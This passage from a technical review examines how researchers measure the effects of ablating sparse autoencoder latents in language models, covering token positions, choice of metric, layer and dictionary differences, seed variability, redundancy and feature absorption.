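Guo and colleagues examined a common way of scoring latents that misses this. They fitted a linear probe, a regression that predicts the log-probability of the answer from the part of the last token's vector that lies along a latent's direction. They then used the probe to predict the effect of ablating the latent at every token except the first. If the latent is never active at the last token, the ablation leaves the probe's input unchanged, so the predicted effect is exactly zero.

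In GPT-2 and two Gemma 2 models, 29% to 37% of the latent-task pairs had a zero or negligible predicted effect but a non-negligible gradient estimate of the ablation effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same was true of one pair in 23. Of the 217 such pairs across all four models, 213 involved a latent that was never active at the last token. The cutoff for a negligible effect was only a thousandth of a standard deviation of the answer's log-probability, so some of the missed effects may be tiny.

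Averaging the probe's input over all prompt tokens reduced the share of pairs without a prediction to at most 2%. But the predictions were still typically several times too large, and they had the wrong sign in 16% to 54% of cases, depending on the model.

The probe only predicts an ablation effect, but an actual ablation can have the same blind spot if researchers edit only the last token, because a latent that is inactive there has no contribution to subtract. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), a study of GPT-2 small, uses the last real token of each sentence to extract latents, train probes and measure every causal effect. A latent that affects the output only through earlier tokens would count as inert in this design.

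The choice of prompts also affects which latents look inert. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) studies prompts in which GPT-2 completes a sentence with one of two names. Some latents at the last token respond to a particular name. Ablating one of them reduced the logit advantage of the correct name by 0.67 on average when that name was the answer, and had essentially no effect on other prompts. If each name were the answer in one prompt out of twenty, the average effect over all prompts would be about 0.03 logits, which is easy to mistake for no effect.

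The position where researchers measure activation can even determine which latents they test. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (2026) compares picking a latent by its activation on a target word with picking it by its activation just before that word. Latents picked by their activation just before the word were worse at detecting it in all ten models. For interventions, the better method depended on the model.

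### Dividing by the length of the edit

Latents with larger activations produce longer edits, so Noël recommends dividing KL by the length of the edit. In one example, this reverses the conclusion. Noël compared the rarest tenth of latents in a trained dictionary with equally rare latents in an untrained one with random directions. On raw KL, the trained latents had 0.683 times the effect of the random ones (95% interval 0.459 to 0.961). On KL per unit of length, they had 1.687 times the effect (interval 1.171 to 2.498).

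The two ratios differ by a factor of about 2.5, so the edits in the random dictionary must have been roughly 2.5 times as long. The trained latents had less effect because their ablations removed less, although the model was more sensitive to their directions.

Dividing by length doesn't fully correct for this, because for small edits KL grows with the square of the length. At equal sensitivity, an edit four times as long as another still has four times the KL per unit of length. Only dividing by the squared length makes the two equal. By that measure, the trained latents in Noël's example would have about four times the effect of the random ones.

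Whether to use raw KL or KL per unit of length depends on the question. Suppose one latent has an activation of 4 and shifts a logit by 0.05 per unit, while another has an activation of 0.5 and shifts it by 0.4 per unit. Ablating either one shifts the logit by 0.2 and produces the same KL, so the output depends equally on both. The second latent has eight times the KL per unit of length because the model is much more sensitive to its direction. Raw KL is the right measure of whether a latent is inert in normal use. The normalized figure helps explain why raw KL is small and allows a fairer comparison between dictionaries.

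### The first token of the text

Many models' inputs begin with a special start token, whose residual-stream vector is often unlike any other. Noël found that one Gemma Scope dictionary explained 86.3% of the variance in the residual stream when the first position was left out. With that position included, the explained fraction fell to −3.5, meaning that the squared errors were 4.5 times as large as the variance, because the dictionary reconstructed that one vector in each text so badly.

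How much the first position distorts a statistic depends on the model. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* measures the share of residual stream variance that lies along the most variable direction. Dropping the first position reduced this share from 96.66% to 3.89% in GPT-2, but only from 98.24% to 91.25% in Llama-3.1-8B. In Gemma-2-2B, run without a start token, the share was under 9% with or without the first position. Consistent with this, *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B have massive activations only when the start token is present.

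Removing the start token from the input is a poor solution, though, because every Gemma model tested in the same paper predicted text less well without it. Keeping the token in the input but excluding it from the edits and averages is safer. Guo and colleagues leave the first position unedited in every ablation. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, masks start, end and padding tokens in all its evaluations because some dictionaries, including Gemma Scope, were not trained on them. However, this exclusion makes a latent that is active only at the first position look inactive, even if ablating it there would disrupt the whole text.

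### KL, top-token changes and signed changes

The same ablation can look substantial on one measure and negligible on another. Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens and gives one a probability of 0.9. An ablation that reduces the logit difference by 0.2 lowers this probability to about 0.88. The KL divergence is about 0.0019 nats, and the top token stays the same. Changing the top token would take a shift of 2.2 in the logit difference. If the two probabilities were 0.501 and 0.499, a shift of 0.005 would be enough, and the KL divergence would be about 0.000003 nats.

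Counting how often the top token changes will make most latents look inert, because ablating a single latent rarely moves the logits far enough to change it. This measure also ranks latents differently. Noël computed several measures from the same ablations of 1,500 latents and correlated each with how strongly the latent's direction affects the logits through the direct path. The rank correlation was 0.295 for raw KL, 0.232 for the absolute change in the top token's probability, and 0.100 for whether the top token changed. The last correlation may be lower partly because top-token changes are rare, which makes any correlation harder to detect. Noël couldn't separate this effect from a real difference between the measures and recommends reporting both kinds of measure.

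Logit changes have a different weakness, which is that a latent can pass a logit threshold and still barely affect the model's predictions. Cho and colleagues ablated 2,872 latents in Llama-3.1-8B, each aligned with a particular word, and in 69.7% of cases the average logit of that word changed by more than 0.1. If the word has a probability of 0.5 and the other logits stay fixed, a change of 0.1 gives a KL of 0.00125 nats. If its probability is 0.01, the KL is about 0.00005 nats. If the ablation moves all the logits by the same amount, the predictions don't change at all.

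Signed measures can hide effects because increases and decreases cancel out. In Noël's ablations, 46% raised the top token's probability and 54% lowered it. If every change were one percentage point, the average would be a drop of 0.08 points, less than a tenth of the size of each change. Noël's correlations show the same problem. Direct-path strength had a rank correlation of 0.232 with the absolute change in the top token's probability but only 0.022 with the signed change, which looks like no relationship.

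A signed average is still the right way to test a prediction about direction. Cho and colleagues expected ablating a word's latent to lower that word's logit, so they tested for a decrease. An average near zero would have counted against that prediction, but it would not have shown that the ablations had no effect.

KL avoids cancellation because it is never negative. However, the common shortcut of estimating effects from gradients, which works for a logit, gives zero for every latent when applied to KL. This is because KL's slope is zero at the unedited output. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) therefore uses real ablations.

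### What a claim of a near-null effect should state

Researchers who claim that ablating a latent barely changes the output should first state which tokens they edited, where they read the output and how they chose those positions. Sampling randomly from the tokens where the latent is active is better than taking the few where it activates most strongly, because a random sample supports a conclusion about the other active tokens.

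The strength of that conclusion depends on how many positions are tested. If ablating a latent at six randomly chosen active tokens shows no effect, ablation could still have an effect at up to 39% of the latent's active tokens, at 95% confidence. With 60 tokens, the limit is about 5%. Tokens where the latent is inactive and latents that never activate should be counted separately, as *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* does for dead latents.

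A claim that a latent is inert should also name the measure, state whether it is signed, and give the raw value alongside any normalized one. The spread across tokens matters as much as the average, since a latent with a large effect at one token in fifty can have a median effect near zero. A matched control gives the reader something to compare the effect with.

Finally, a study should report its detection threshold, the smallest effect it could have distinguished from zero. Li leaves out latents whose ablation changes the encoder's output by less than one part in 10,000 of its length. This cutoff was meant to avoid dividing by zero, but readers can also use it to see how small an effect the study can handle. For language models, the number format can set the limit. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, neighboring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so rounding can change a logit in that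 range by up to about 0.06. At a probability of 0.5, an error of that size corresponds to a KL of about 0.0005 nats. If the logits were rounded this way, a measured effect of 0.0003 nats could be entirely rounding error, and a real effect of similar size could be reported as zero.

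## Do the layer and the training of the dictionary change the result?

Even with careful measurement, ablating a concept's latent can have a clear effect at one layer, or in one dictionary, and almost none in another. To compare layers and dictionaries fairly, researchers need a concept they can find in all of them. Cho and colleagues used single words. They ablated latents tied to one word in 208 conditions, each pairing a layer of one of five models with a dictionary trained for that layer.

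### Latents tied to one word

Every token in a model's vocabulary has an embedding, the vector that represents it before the first layer. Cho and colleagues computed the cosine between each latent's decoder direction and every embedding, and took the token with the highest cosine as the latent's target. They kept the latent if this cosine was above 0.2 and the gap between the highest and second-highest cosines, divided by the highest, was in the top 1% for that layer. Cosines of 0.6 and 0.3, for example, give a value of 0.5. The method uses no activations, so it works the same way on every dictionary. But Noël's rerun on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B yielded fewer than half as many latents as the original paper reports, and the reason is unknown.

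They ran the models on 4,096 passages of 128 tokens, subtracted each latent's contribution wherever it was active, and averaged the change in the target word's logit at those tokens. If a latent is active on its own target word, this logit is for the word immediately repeating, which is usually unlikely, so a large change in it may hardly affect the overall predictions.

For each latent, they also ablated five random latents from the same dictionary whose average activations were within a factor of two of its own, and measured the same logit at the same tokens. This rules out the possibility that word latents have larger effects only because they are more strongly active overall. The control is weaker than it looks, because a random latent is inactive at most tokens. Many of the controls may have been inactive where the word latent was active, and ablating them there would have removed nothing.

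The selection method picks latents whose directions resemble the target's embedding, so another set of controls tests whether that resemblance explains the effect. In five layers of Gemma-2-2B, 315 other latents had a cosine with the target's embedding within 0.02 of the word latent's. Ablating them changed the target's logit by a median of +0.00004, compared with −0.0032 for the word latents, so resemblance doesn't explain the effect in that model. It may explain much of the effect in layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B. The most similar controls available there lowered the logit by 1.32 on average, compared with 1.91 for the word latents, even though they resembled the embedding much less.

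### Significant effects can be tiny

In 178 of the 208 conditions, the word latents lowered their target's logit significantly more than the controls did, after correction for the number of tests. Of the other 30 conditions, 24 were in Gemma-3-1B. The last column of the table gives the share of latents whose target kept roughly its old rank, which matters for the comparison of dictionary families below.

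| Model | Dictionary | Significant layers | Median change in target logit | Rank at most doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | −0.0024 | 70.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.0050 | 68.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Gemma Scope | 42 of 42 | −0.0055 | 62.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | −0.0030 | 90.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.0270 | 68.4% |
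| Llama-3.1-8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | −0.3744 | 97.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | −0.0031 | 95.5% |

The test compares ranks, so it shows whether word latents tend to lower the logit more than controls, but not by how much. Because the controls' effects are so close to zero, a very small effect is enough to pass. All 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B passed with Gemma Scope, although the median logit change was only 0.0024. Even for a word with a probability of 0.5, a shift of that size gives a KL divergence of about 7 × 10⁻⁷ nats. The means are much larger than the medians because a minority of latents have strong effects.

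The effect also depends on the kind of word a latent is tied to. Ablation changed the target's logit by more than 0.1 for 58% of latents tied to digits and numbers, 38% of those tied to function words such as "the", and 13% of those tied to content nouns. More than half of the 26,594 latents counted were tied to content nouns. The count pools models and layers, so part of the difference between categories may reflect which models and layers each kind of latent tends to occur in.

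### Early layers and late layers

In Gemma-2-2B, ablations in the last quarter of the layers changed the target's logit more than ablations in the first quarter. The mean change grew from 0.020 to 0.262 with Gemma Scope, a factor of 13, and from 0.006 to 0.182 with BatchTopK, a factor of 30. In Gemma-3-1B, the factors were about 4 and 3. For Gemma-2-9B, the layer-by-layer figures give a factor of 6 between the first ten layers and the last ten.

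In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, the mean change was larger in early layers. It peaked at 1.83 in layer 1, and its average over the first eight layers was about 2.4 times its average over the last eight. But when *LangFIR* (2026) ablated the two latents most specific to each of several languages in the same model, the loss on text in that language generally rose more for latents from later layers. English was an exception, with almost no change at most layers. Whether later latents have larger effects therefore depends on the model and on what the latents represent.

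One of Noël's findings doesn't fit a natural explanation for the Gemma result, which is that an edit near the end reaches the final matrix almost directly, while many later layers can modify an early edit. If direct influence dominated near the end, the strength of a latent's direct path to the logits should predict its ablation effect best there. In Gemma-2-2B, it predicted the effect better at layers 5 and 12 (pooled rank correlation 0.349) than at layers 19 and 24 (0.088). Noël could not explain this.

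Cho and colleagues also measured how ablation affects the layers between the ablated layer and the output. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to the vector at an intermediate layer to see which tokens it would make most likely. By this measure, early ablations disturbed the layers after them 4 to 16 times as much in total as late ablations did.

Much of that ratio could come from the number of later layers, if the total is a sum over them. In a model with 26 layers, a layer in the first quarter has about 22 layers after it, and one in the last quarter has about three, so an equal disturbance in every later layer would give a ratio of about seven. But the effects of early edits don't disappear immediately. In the Gemma models, for 92% to 100% of the edited layers, ablating word latents disturbed at least one later layer significantly more than ablating controls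 did. A latent whose ablation barely changes the output can therefore still affect what later layers compute.

It is hard to say how much ablating a latent affects the latents in the next layer. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, set one latent to zero in three small Pythia models and encoded the next layer with that layer's own TopK dictionary. The set of active latents there changed in 74% to 89% of cases. The strongest latent that TopK leaves out is usually just below the cutoff, so a small edit is enough to swap it with one that was kept. Each swap makes one activation drop to zero and another jump from zero.

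These swaps made up 73% to 84% of the squared change in the next layer's activations. In a ReLU dictionary, which has no such cutoff, latents that switched on or off accounted for only 5%. When Li decoded the swapped latents back into a vector, the change was larger than the one in the model itself. Counting the later latents that an ablation switches on or off therefore exaggerates its effect on the model.

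### Effects on later tokens

Attention in the layers after an edit can also carry its effect to later tokens, and an edit at a later layer leaves fewer layers to do this. Noël measured this spread in Gemma-2-2B by dividing the KL divergence three tokens after the ablated token by the KL divergence at the ablated token.

| Edited layer | Layers remaining | Effect three tokens later, relative to immediate effect |
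|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 0.384 |
| 12 | 13 | 0.360 |
| 19 | 6 | 0.078 |
| 24 | 1 | 0.021 |

The ratio falls by a factor of 18, but not in proportion to the layers remaining. It barely changes between layers 5 and 12 and then drops steeply. Noël had predicted a power law before seeing the data, but its forecasts of 0.760 for layer 5 and 0.003 for layer 24, the two ends of the range, were wrong. Only the prediction that the ratio would fall at every step held, and four numbers in random order would do that once in 24 times. The ratio could also fall because the immediate effect grows with depth, as it does for word latents in this model, rather than because the effect on later tokens shrinks.

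Experiments on whole layers also support this. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) skipped single layers of Llama 3.1 70B on math problems. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model changed predictions at the current token considerably but hardly changed those at later tokens.

Measuring the output only at the ablated token therefore misses more of the effect of ablating latents in early layers. If the ratio were 0.384 at each of the next three tokens, the effects on those tokens would add up to 115% of the immediate effect. With a ratio of 0.021, they would add up to 6%.

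### Does a stable rank mean that the latent is redundant?

This comparison uses dictionaries from three sources. Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU. LlamaScope, a public collection for Llama-3.1-8B, started as TopK dictionaries that its makers converted to JumpReLU. The BatchTopK dictionaries come from the research community and apply the TopK limit to a whole batch of tokens instead of to each token.

Cho and colleagues compared these families by how much ablating a latent changed the target word's rank among all tokens. They counted a latent as "recovered" if the rank number at most doubled. By this measure, 96% to 98% of LlamaScope latents were recovered, compared with 62% to 71% of Gemma Scope latents on the Gemma-2 models. They concluded that LlamaScope latents are locally redundant, meaning that other latents carry the same word.

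The rank comes from a logit lens at the edited layer, before any later layer has run, so "recovery" doesn't mean that anything responded to the ablation. The rank may stay the same because the rest of the vector still points to the word, or because the latent contributed very little. Lowering a logit by 0.003 will rarely double a word's rank, whether or not another latent represents that word. At least 99.96% of the random control latents also "recovered", though there is no reason to expect a random latent to be a redundant copy of the word.

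The two LlamaScope results probably need different explanations. In DeepSeek-R1-8B, the median change in the output logit was 0.003, so a small contribution is enough to explain the stable rank. In Llama-3.1-8B, the median was 0.374. The rest of the vector may well still point to the word at the edited layer, but the latent can't be fully redundant, because removing it lowers the word's logit at the output. A direct test of redundancy would ablate the latent together with its supposed substitutes.

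The comparison also can't separate the effect of the dictionary family from that of the model, because Cho and colleagues tested LlamaScope only on Llama-3.1-8B and its derivative DeepSeek-R1-8B. Within Gemma Scope, the share of stable ranks ranged from 62% in Gemma-2-9B to 91% in Gemma-3-1B, so the model alone can make a large difference. The dictionary matters too: on Gemma-3-1B, the share was 68% with BatchTopK, compared with 91% with Gemma Scope.

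### A comparison whose sign reverses

Comparing dictionaries for the same model avoids this problem. Cho and colleagues found 627 cases in which a Gemma Scope and a BatchTopK dictionary for the same layer both had a latent for the same word. Ablating the BatchTopK latent moved the word's rank by 278 places on average, compared with 196 for the Gemma Scope latent. This might suggest that latents matter more when the dictionary limits how many can be active.

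A more controlled comparison, using dictionaries of equal size from the same source for layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B, gave the opposite result. Across 142 pairs of latents matched by word, the JumpReLU latents moved the rank by 311 places and the TopK latents by 200. Cho and colleagues conclude that the activation function alone can't explain the difference between families, and that the cause must lie elsewhere in the training, such as in the text, the dictionary size or the way the decoder is scaled.

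Even the controlled result depends on the measure. In the same group of dictionaries, at nearly equal sparsity, TopK latents lowered the target's logit by 0.152 on average and JumpReLU latents by 0.039. These averages cover all the word latents in each dictionary, not just the matched pairs, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. Still, the data don't show which activation function makes single latents matter more.

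There is better evidence that other training choices matter. Cho and colleagues compared two JumpReLU dictionaries at the same layer, the community's and Gemma Scope. The median damage to the word's rank was 2.06 in the community's and 0.51 in Gemma Scope, on a scale where each unit is a doubling. They suggest that Gemma Scope's unit-length decoder directions keep each edit small. Scaling alone can't do this, because doubling a direction's length and halving the latent's activation gives exactly the same edit. If the constraint matters, it must change what the dictionary learns.

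### Fewer active latents per token

A dictionary with fewer active latents reconstructs the same vector from fewer contributions, so each contribution should be larger. Suppose k latents of equal strength reconstruct h. If their directions are at right angles, each contributes a vector of length |h|/√k, and halving k multiplies that length by 1.41. If they all point the same way, each contributes |h|/k, and halving k doubles the length. KL divergence grows with the square of the edit, so at equal sensitivity, halving k should make the effect of each ablation two to four times as large.

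One of Noël's six dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B has 41 active latents per token instead of 82. Noël compared it with two dictionaries whose decoder directions stayed close to their random starting values. In the larger of the two comparisons, its latents had 2.30 times the effect per unit of edit length. The standard dictionary, with 82 active latents, had ratios of 1.11 and 1.36 against the same two. Dividing 2.30 by these ratios suggests that halving the number of active latents multiplied the effect per unit of length by roughly 1.7 to 2.1. The argument above predicts 1.41 to 2 for this measure, because dividing by length cancels one of the two factors of length in KL.

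Cho and colleagues varied k more widely in TopK dictionaries for layer 1 of the same model. The mean drop in the target's logit was 0.036 at k = 100, 0.060 at 75, 0.094 at 50 and 0.152 at 25. Logits change in proportion to the edit, so cutting k from 100 to 25 should double the drop if the latents' directions are at right angles and quadruple it if they are parallel. It grew by a factor of 4.2.

This pattern doesn't hold for every dictionary or every latent. In JumpReLU dictionaries with L0 values of 14, 26 and 95, the mean drop stayed at about 0.04. Perhaps the extra latents covered other parts of the vector and left the word's own latent as strong as before. Even in the TopK dictionaries, the rank correlation between k and the effects of individual latents was only 0.077, so k barely predicts which latents are weak. Comparisons between dictionaries should still match L0, because otherwise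 a difference in how finely they divide the vector can look like a difference in how well they capture what the model uses.

### Different random seeds

A dictionary's training starts from random numbers, and changing only these can change which latents it learns. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK dictionaries that differed only in their random seed. They matched the latents one to one and counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine of at least 0.7 with those of its match. The shared fraction was 30% in dictionaries of 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B and 42% in smaller dictionaries for Pythia-160M. Even with nine seeds for Pythia-160M, about 35% of latents appeared in only one dictionary.

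Larger dictionaries and larger values of k reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. ReLU dictionaries overlapped more than TopK ones. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every Gemma Scope dictionary started from the same seed. The shared seed probably increased the agreement that Noël found between Gemma Scope dictionaries on where matched latents peak.

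How much ablating latents changes the loss is related to whether they recur across training seeds. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK dictionaries on layer 7 of GPT-2. About 52% of latents recurred in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about 10% were seed-specific, reappearing in at most 5%. The seed-specific latents were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the recurring ones. To compensate, they removed four seed-specific latents for every recurring latent, but the loss still rose much less than when they removed the recurring ones. They removed whole groups from the reconstruction, so the result doesn't show the effect of any single latent. But it suggests that many of the weak latents in one dictionary would not appear in a dictionary trained with another seed.

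The strongest latents in GPT-2 are an exception. Delisle and Tan found that most of them are also specific to one seed, but they make up a tiny part of the dictionary.

Longer training doesn't remove seed-specific latents. After 10 billion training tokens, they still made up about 8% of the GPT-2 dictionary. Their individual directions differ between seeds, but as a group they lie in nearly the same part of the vector space. Gerasimov and colleagues infer that dictionaries trained from different seeds often divide the same region differently. If so, a near-null effect from ablating one of these latents is little evidence of whether the model uses the region as a whole.

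Dictionaries that share a region may still be unable to reproduce each other's ablations. In the experiments on image encoders, Li paired each latent with its match in each of four dictionaries trained from other seeds. For each pair, Li fitted a weighted sum of all the latents in the second dictionary to imitate the first latent's contribution, then removed that sum instead of the latent's own contribution. Each combination of encoder, layer and dictionary size had 2,560 pairs, of which between 544 and 2,048 were poor matches. Among the poor matches in any one combination, at most 11 replacements changed the output in nearly the same way as the original ablation.

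## Is the removed latent's work also done by other latents?

When ablating a latent barely changes the output, other latents may be supplying the same information. Researchers often call this redundancy, a term that covers three different arrangements. In sharing, several latents activate on the same token, and each adds part of one concept's vector. In feature splitting, each latent activates on different inputs, so one might activate on a word in lowercase and another on the same word in capitals. In absorption, the latent named after a concept does not activate on some inputs that contain it, because a more specific latent adds the concept's vector there.

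Suppose ten latents carry one concept equally. KL divergence grows with the square of the share removed, which gives these effects, as percentages of the KL from removing the whole concept:

| | Sharing | Splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating one latent, at tokens where it is active | 1% | 100% |
| Ablating one latent, averaged over all tokens with the concept | 1% | 10% |
| Sum of the ten averages | 10% | 100% |

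When absorption occurs, ablating the general latent has the full effect where that latent is active and no effect where a more specific latent is active instead.

Of the three arrangements, only sharing could explain why the typical latent had so small an effect in Noël's study. Noël measured each latent at the tokens where it is most active, and splitting and absorption don't weaken a latent there. Delisle and Tan instead averaged the rise in loss over all tokens, and splitting does lower that average.

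### What joint ablation measures

The direct test for sharing, still missing for the LlamaScope latents that Cho and colleagues call redundant, is to ablate the suspected substitutes in the same forward pass and compare the result with the separate ablations. Let δᵢ be the edit that removes latent i. The small-edit formula then gives

KL(all together) ≈ sum of the separate KLs + sum over pairs of δᵢᵀGδⱼ

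A pair's term is positive if the two edits change the output probabilities in similar ways, zero if their effects are unrelated, and negative if they oppose each other. For n latents with equal separate effects, the joint effect is 1 + (n − 1)c times the sum of the separate ones, where c is the average cosine between pairs of edits, computed with G so that it compares their effects on the output. Ten latents with identical effects have c = 1, so their joint effect is 10 times the sum. With c = 0.1 it is still 1.9 times the sum, so even slight overlap can make the joint effect of a large group much larger than the separate effects suggest.

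The ratio can exceed one even when no latent is a backup for another. When latents share a concept, each contributes, but their separate effects look tiny mainly because KL grows roughly with the square of a small logit shift. Measuring the logit shifts directly distinguishes this case from a true backup. If ten latents share a concept equally, removing one shifts the logit by a tenth as much as removing all ten, so the separate shifts add up to the joint shift. If two latents are backups for each other, the later layers need only one of them, so the logit shifts only when both are removed.

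Accuracy is a poor measure for comparing single and joint ablations. Suppose the correct answer leads by 2 logits and nine latents each contribute 0.3 logits to that lead. Removing any one of them leaves the answer unchanged, while removing all nine lowers the lead by 2.7 logits and changes the answer. Accuracy would therefore show an effect only for the joint ablation, even though the latents' contributions simply add.

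Removing many latents at once also damages the vector in ways unrelated to the concept, so researchers compare the result with removing random sets of the same size and similar activations. The edits can still differ in length, because length also depends on the angles between the latents. If nine latents have equal activations and pairwise cosines of 0.3, removing them makes an edit 1.84 times as long as removing nine latents at right angles. If the output is equally sensitive to both edits, the extra length alone makes the KL divergence 3.4 times as large. Subtracting a random vector as long as the joint edit would control for this difference.

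### Many latents for one attribute

There is good evidence that dictionaries use several latents for what people would call one concept. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) studied sentences that mention two people and then repeat one name, where GPT-2 small has to predict the other. Dictionaries trained on these sentences tended to split binary concepts, such as whether the repeated name came first or second, into many more than two latents with no clear interpretation. The paper also reproduces this over-splitting in toy models, so it may not be specific to the task.

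We can't tell from the number of latents whether they are active on different sentences or all on the same ones. Makelov and colleagues tested control by choosing which latents to remove and add for each sentence. Noël notes that these edits change two, four or six latents at a time, so they don't isolate what one latent contributes. Standard benchmarks may not help either. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that a dictionary can score well while splitting one of the network's features into several latents.

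Chanin and colleagues found a cleaner split in a Gemma Scope dictionary for the first layer of Gemma-2-2B. One latent is active on tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that begin with a capital "L". They looked for such splits by training a classifier on the best k latents and checking whether its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, jumped when they added one more. For the letter L, the score jumped when they added a second latent.

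A token can't begin with both forms of the letter, so these two latents should rarely be active together, and ablating either should have its full effect on the words that activate it. But the classifier would probably fail to detect two latents that share the same work, because if both are active on the same tokens, the second adds little to the classification, even if each supplies half of the vector the model uses.

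### How "short" loses its "starts with S" latent

Chanin and colleagues showed that absorption follows from the training objective, using a toy model with four orthogonal features. When the features occurred independently, the dictionary learned one latent for each. When feature 1 occurred only with feature 0, the latent for feature 0 no longer activated if feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 pointed along the sum of both features' directions.

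The change reduces the sparsity penalty without harming the reconstruction. If decoder directions have length one, representing the sum of the two features with two latents incurs an L1 penalty of 2, while a single latent along the diagonal incurs √2, or about 1.41. Feature 1 never occurs alone, so it needs no latent of its own. In this toy model, feature 0 occurred on 25% of inputs and feature 1 on 5%. The latent that seems to represent feature 0 is therefore inactive on a fifth of the inputs that contain it, and ablating it there has no effect.

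The same thing happens with the word "short" in a sparse autoencoder trained on a real language model. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B prompts that list words with their first letters and then ask for the first letter of a new word. In a layer-3 sparse autoencoder, latent 6510 is active on most words that begin with S, but not on "short". Latent 1085 is active on forms of "short". When the researchers ablated the active latents one at a time on "short", ablating latent 1085 had by far the largest effect on the logit of the correct letter minus the average logit of the other letters.

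To find out why, they trained a linear probe for "starts with S", which gives a direction in the residual stream. Latent 1085 has a cosine of only 0.12 with that direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it activates about five times as strongly, so the two latents add similar amounts of the direction. When they removed this component from latent 1085 and repeated the ablation, the effect was no longer significant. Because the cosine is 0.12, the component makes up only 1.4% of the squared length of what the ablation removed, but it accounted for nearly all of the effect on spelling.

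A researcher who ablated only latent 6510 on this word would measure no effect and might conclude that the model stores the first letter in several places. The result of ablating latent 1085 alone is evidence against that. On this token, the letter information is mainly in latent 1085, even though the label of latent 6510 suggests it would be there. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

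### Close matches that are never active

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, found silent latents that don't depend on a more specific concept. Bal trained a toy model to store 32 features in 8 dimensions, and it represented 22 of the features well. Because the features' true directions were known, Bal could match each feature to the latent with the most similar decoder direction, then present inputs containing only that feature. Bal compared a good dictionary, with 4 active latents per input, with a degraded one that had 13.

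In the first run, the matched latent was never active on 500 such inputs for 17 of the 22 features in the degraded dictionary and 2 of 22 in the good one. The abstract says the 17 features passed the usual standard for recovery, a cosine of at least 0.90, but that doesn't fit the rest of the paper. Only about 11% of features had a match that close at this setting, which is two or three out of 22, and Bal names just one of the 17 as passing, with a cosine of 0.92. Most of the others were probably poor matches, and a latent whose direction differs from the feature's can be expected to stay inactive on these inputs.

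A second run with deterministic training gives a better estimate. In the degraded dictionary, 18 features had a close match, and 3 of the matching latents were silent. In the good dictionary, all 22 features had a close match, and 2 of the matching latents were silent. Neither figure is a reliable rate, because each comes from one training run and the number of close matches in the degraded dictionary changed a lot between runs.

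The silent matches in the second run occur because the toy model stored some pairs of features in almost exactly opposite directions. Features 1 and 8, for example, have a cosine of −0.9998. Latent 78 in the good dictionary points along feature 1, but Bal's matching ignores the sign of the cosine, so it picks latent 78 as the best match for feature 8 as well. Activations can't be negative, so latent 78 is active for feature 1 and silent for feature 8. Other latents have to reconstruct feature 8, and whatever they miss is left in the reconstruction error.

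Ablating latent 78 on inputs with feature 8 therefore does nothing. But when Bal subtracted the latent's direction on inputs without feature 8, the feature's output rose by 310 times the average change in the other features' outputs. All five silent matches in the second run behaved this way, with ratios between 143 and 310. The edit works because the direction is right, and it would work whichever latent normally supplied that direction. Checking how often a latent is active on inputs with the concept takes one pass through the encoder, and it prevents researchers from mistaking this kind of zero ablation effect for evidence of redundancy.

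Bal also audited a public dictionary for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts with eight positive and eight negative prompts each. The true directions aren't known, so Bal estimated each one from the difference between average activations and lowered the standard for a match to a cosine of 0.5. Seven concepts passed, and one of the seven matched latents was never active, which gives a 95% interval of 0.4% to 58% for the proportion of inactive latents. Bal recorded activations only at the last token of each prompt, so the inactive latent may have been active earlier in the text.

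Weak matches between concepts and latents may be a bigger problem in this dictionary than silent latents. A single latent was the nearest match for 8 of the 83 concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, so we can learn little about any of them by ablating it.

### A family of 194 latents

Joint ablation is more informative when a study also reports single ablations, as Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) do in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*. The model, PolarBERT, condenses the light pulses from each event recorded by the IceCube detector in the Antarctic ice into a vector of 256 numbers. One small network, the direction head, uses this vector to predict the neutrino's direction. A second, the uncertainty head, predicts how far off that prediction will be.

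The dictionary has 1,024 latents, of which about 16 are active on an average event. One latent responds to bright, clean events. A family of 194 latents shows the same broad trend, with less activation as the share of "auxiliary" pulses rises. Auxiliary pulses are ones the detector didn't fully digitize, and they are more likely to be noise. Another family, of 135 latents, shows the opposite trend. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues removed single latents and whole groups, with these results in their main dictionary:

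| Latents removed | Change in angular error | Change in predicted log error |
|---|---|---|
| Bright-clean latent | +0.03° | +0.31 |
| Two clean latents | +0.03° | +0.32 |
| Five most frequent clean latents | +0.02° | +0.37 |
| All 194 clean latents | −0.02° | +0.78 |
| Main auxiliary latent | 0.00° | −0.059 |
| All 135 auxiliary latents | −0.01° | −0.085 |

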